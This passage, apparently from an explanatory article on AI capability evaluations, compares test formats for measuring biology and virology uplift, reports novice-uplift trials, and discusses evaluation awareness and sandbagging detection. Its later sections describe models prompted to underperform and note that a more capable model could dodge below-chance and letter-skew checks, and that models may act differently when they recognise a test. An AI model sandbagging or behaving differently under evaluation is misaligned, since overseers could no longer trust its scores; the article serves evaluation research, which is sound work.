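| Long-Form Virology | Task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

The exception, Long-Form Virology, gave everyone the key scientific paper, which probably left the models less to add.

The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. All-or-nothing marking also exaggerates the contrast. If every virology question had six statements and errors were independent, novices would have judged about 61% of statements correctly without models and 81% with them. The benefit was real, since novices with models also did better on a measure that gives partial credit for coming close to the right set of statements.

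The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because novices had up to 90 minutes per question on these multiple-response tests, while experts had 15 to 30. Experts still scored higher on a test of molecular biology methods, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

On most tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who used models. On the molecular biology test, it scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. The novices evidently missed right answers that the models could supply. Scale AI, which led the study, concludes that tests should move from single questions to interactive tasks. The study cannot show which question format best predicts uplift, because each format came with different subjects.

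Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, which users can easily recognise. If developers adopted this, testers could not distinguish deliberately wrong answers from ignorance, so they could not correct scores for them as they can for refusals. They would need to test a version of the model without the safeguard.

### A trial in a real laboratory

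*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests.

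The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. The most promising task for the models was growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, but that difference fell just short of significance. An analysis that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures.

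The result is better evidence against a very large effect from those models than against a modest one. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and they estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models might also help more.

The trial is still a reason to be cautious about question-based tests. The researchers chose the models for their high scores on biology tests, including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. In another study, similar models helped novices outscore experts on virology questions, but the models in the trial did not clearly help novices finish the laboratory work. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

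Written plans are closer to real work than multiple-choice answers, but neither shows whether someone can do the work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. The study measured planning, and a novice may be unable to carry out a good plan.

### Users who can recognise a good answer

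In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, which affects how useful a model's less likely answers are.

In the earlier example, the model prefers "carbon dioxide" to the right answer, "argon", but gives "argon" at least once in ten samples 89% of the time. A user who picks one of the ten at random is right 20% of the time, no better than after asking once. A user who takes the most common answer over many samples almost always gets carbon dioxide. But a user who recognises the right answer nine times out of ten when it appears succeeds 80% of the time (0.89 × 0.9). Asking the model to choose among its own answers would not help a novice who cannot recognise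 the right one, because the model ranks carbon dioxide first.

Users without expertise can sometimes recognise a good answer by trying it. In cybersecurity, a program can often show at once whether an attack works, and a method that succeeds one time in five needs five attempts on average. In a laboratory, each attempt may take days and use up materials. A single written answer is a reasonable measure of help to a novice who cannot check it. To estimate help to an expert, or to anyone with a quick way of checking, a tester should draw many samples and count how often at least one is right.

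### Questions that look like tests

A model might behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, and a question with lettered options looks like a test. Earlier researchers trained probes on models' activations to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests, and took the probes' success as evidence that models recognise tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, asked whether such probes detected only the layout.

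Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish standard test questions from ordinary user requests. The probe labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were put into a test layout. Rewriting the requests in formal academic language without changing their layout had almost no effect. After training on examples of both categories in both layouts, the probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests.

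This undermines the earlier evidence but does not show that models fail to recognise tests. The improved probe may also have learned to tell the source datasets apart, since its training and test examples came from the same datasets. A probe can show what information a model holds, but not whether the model acts on it. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends a more direct check, which is to give the model two versions of the same questions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the scores differ, a tester trying to rule out a danger should use the higher one.

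### Scores below chance

Multiple choice is better than written answers for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a model with no knowledge should still score near chance. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing gives 25 right answers on average. A score of 20 or lower happens about 15% of the time by luck, but a score of 10 or lower happens only about once in 7,000 attempts. A model that scored 10 would probably be using knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. A low score on a test with written answers doesn't provide this evidence, because a model that doesn't know the answers would also score near zero.

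Psychologists also use below-chance scores to detect people who fake memory problems. Such a score is strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake do not score that low. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reports the same pattern in models. Cacioli told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects, and none of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the 10% expected from guessing. When told instead to pick the least likely option, two of the models were able to avoid right answers, and one scored as low as 2.4%.

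The third model, Llama 3 8B, followed the instruction by favouring certain letters. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), it chose E about half the time, even after the options were reordered. It scored 72% when E was right and 4% when A was, and its overall score fell from 38% to 22%, still well above chance. The distribution of letters revealed the underperformance, but the score did not. A more capable model could avoid both a below-chance score and a skewed distribution by answering some questions correctly and spreading its mistakes evenly across the letters.

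A score far below chance can also have innocent causes, such as very convincing wrong options or a faulty answer key. If other models also score below chance on the same questions, the questions are the more likely cause.

### Comparing the formats in practice

| Format | Cost | Guessing | Clues | Refusal | Grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option multiple choice | Low | 25% | Often serious | Often rare when the model may give only a letter, but not always | Misread letters, faulty answer keys |
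| Multiple response | Low to grade, slow to write | Under 2% with six statements | Possible | Varies by model and subject | One mislabelled statement can spoil a question |
| Short written answer | Moderate, since someone must remove ambiguous questions | Near zero | None from options | Can lower the score greatly | Missing right answers, lenient or strict graders |
| Long written answer | High, since experts must write and check rubrics | Near zero for required points | None from options | Can be partial | Vague rubrics, weak graders |
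| Practical task on a computer | High, since someone must build the environment | Usually near zero | Flaws in the environment | Can stop a run partway | Low when a program can check the result |
| Trial with people | Very high | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the safeguards left on | Low for physical results, but small trials leave much to chance |

A good question-based test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, according to SecureBio, while a large laboratory trial costs millions. It therefore makes sense to start with multiple choice and stop there only if the score is low, the model handles the format well and refusals cannot explain the result. If the score is high, the tester can ask the same questions without the options, sample several written answers to each, and move on to tasks if those answers are also good.

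Developers cannot repeat a large trial for every new model, but they can use one to improve the cheaper tests. SecureBio proposes examining where models helped or misled people in a trial, then checking whether scores on related questions show the same pattern. If researchers asked those questions in several formats, they could learn which format best predicts where people succeed.
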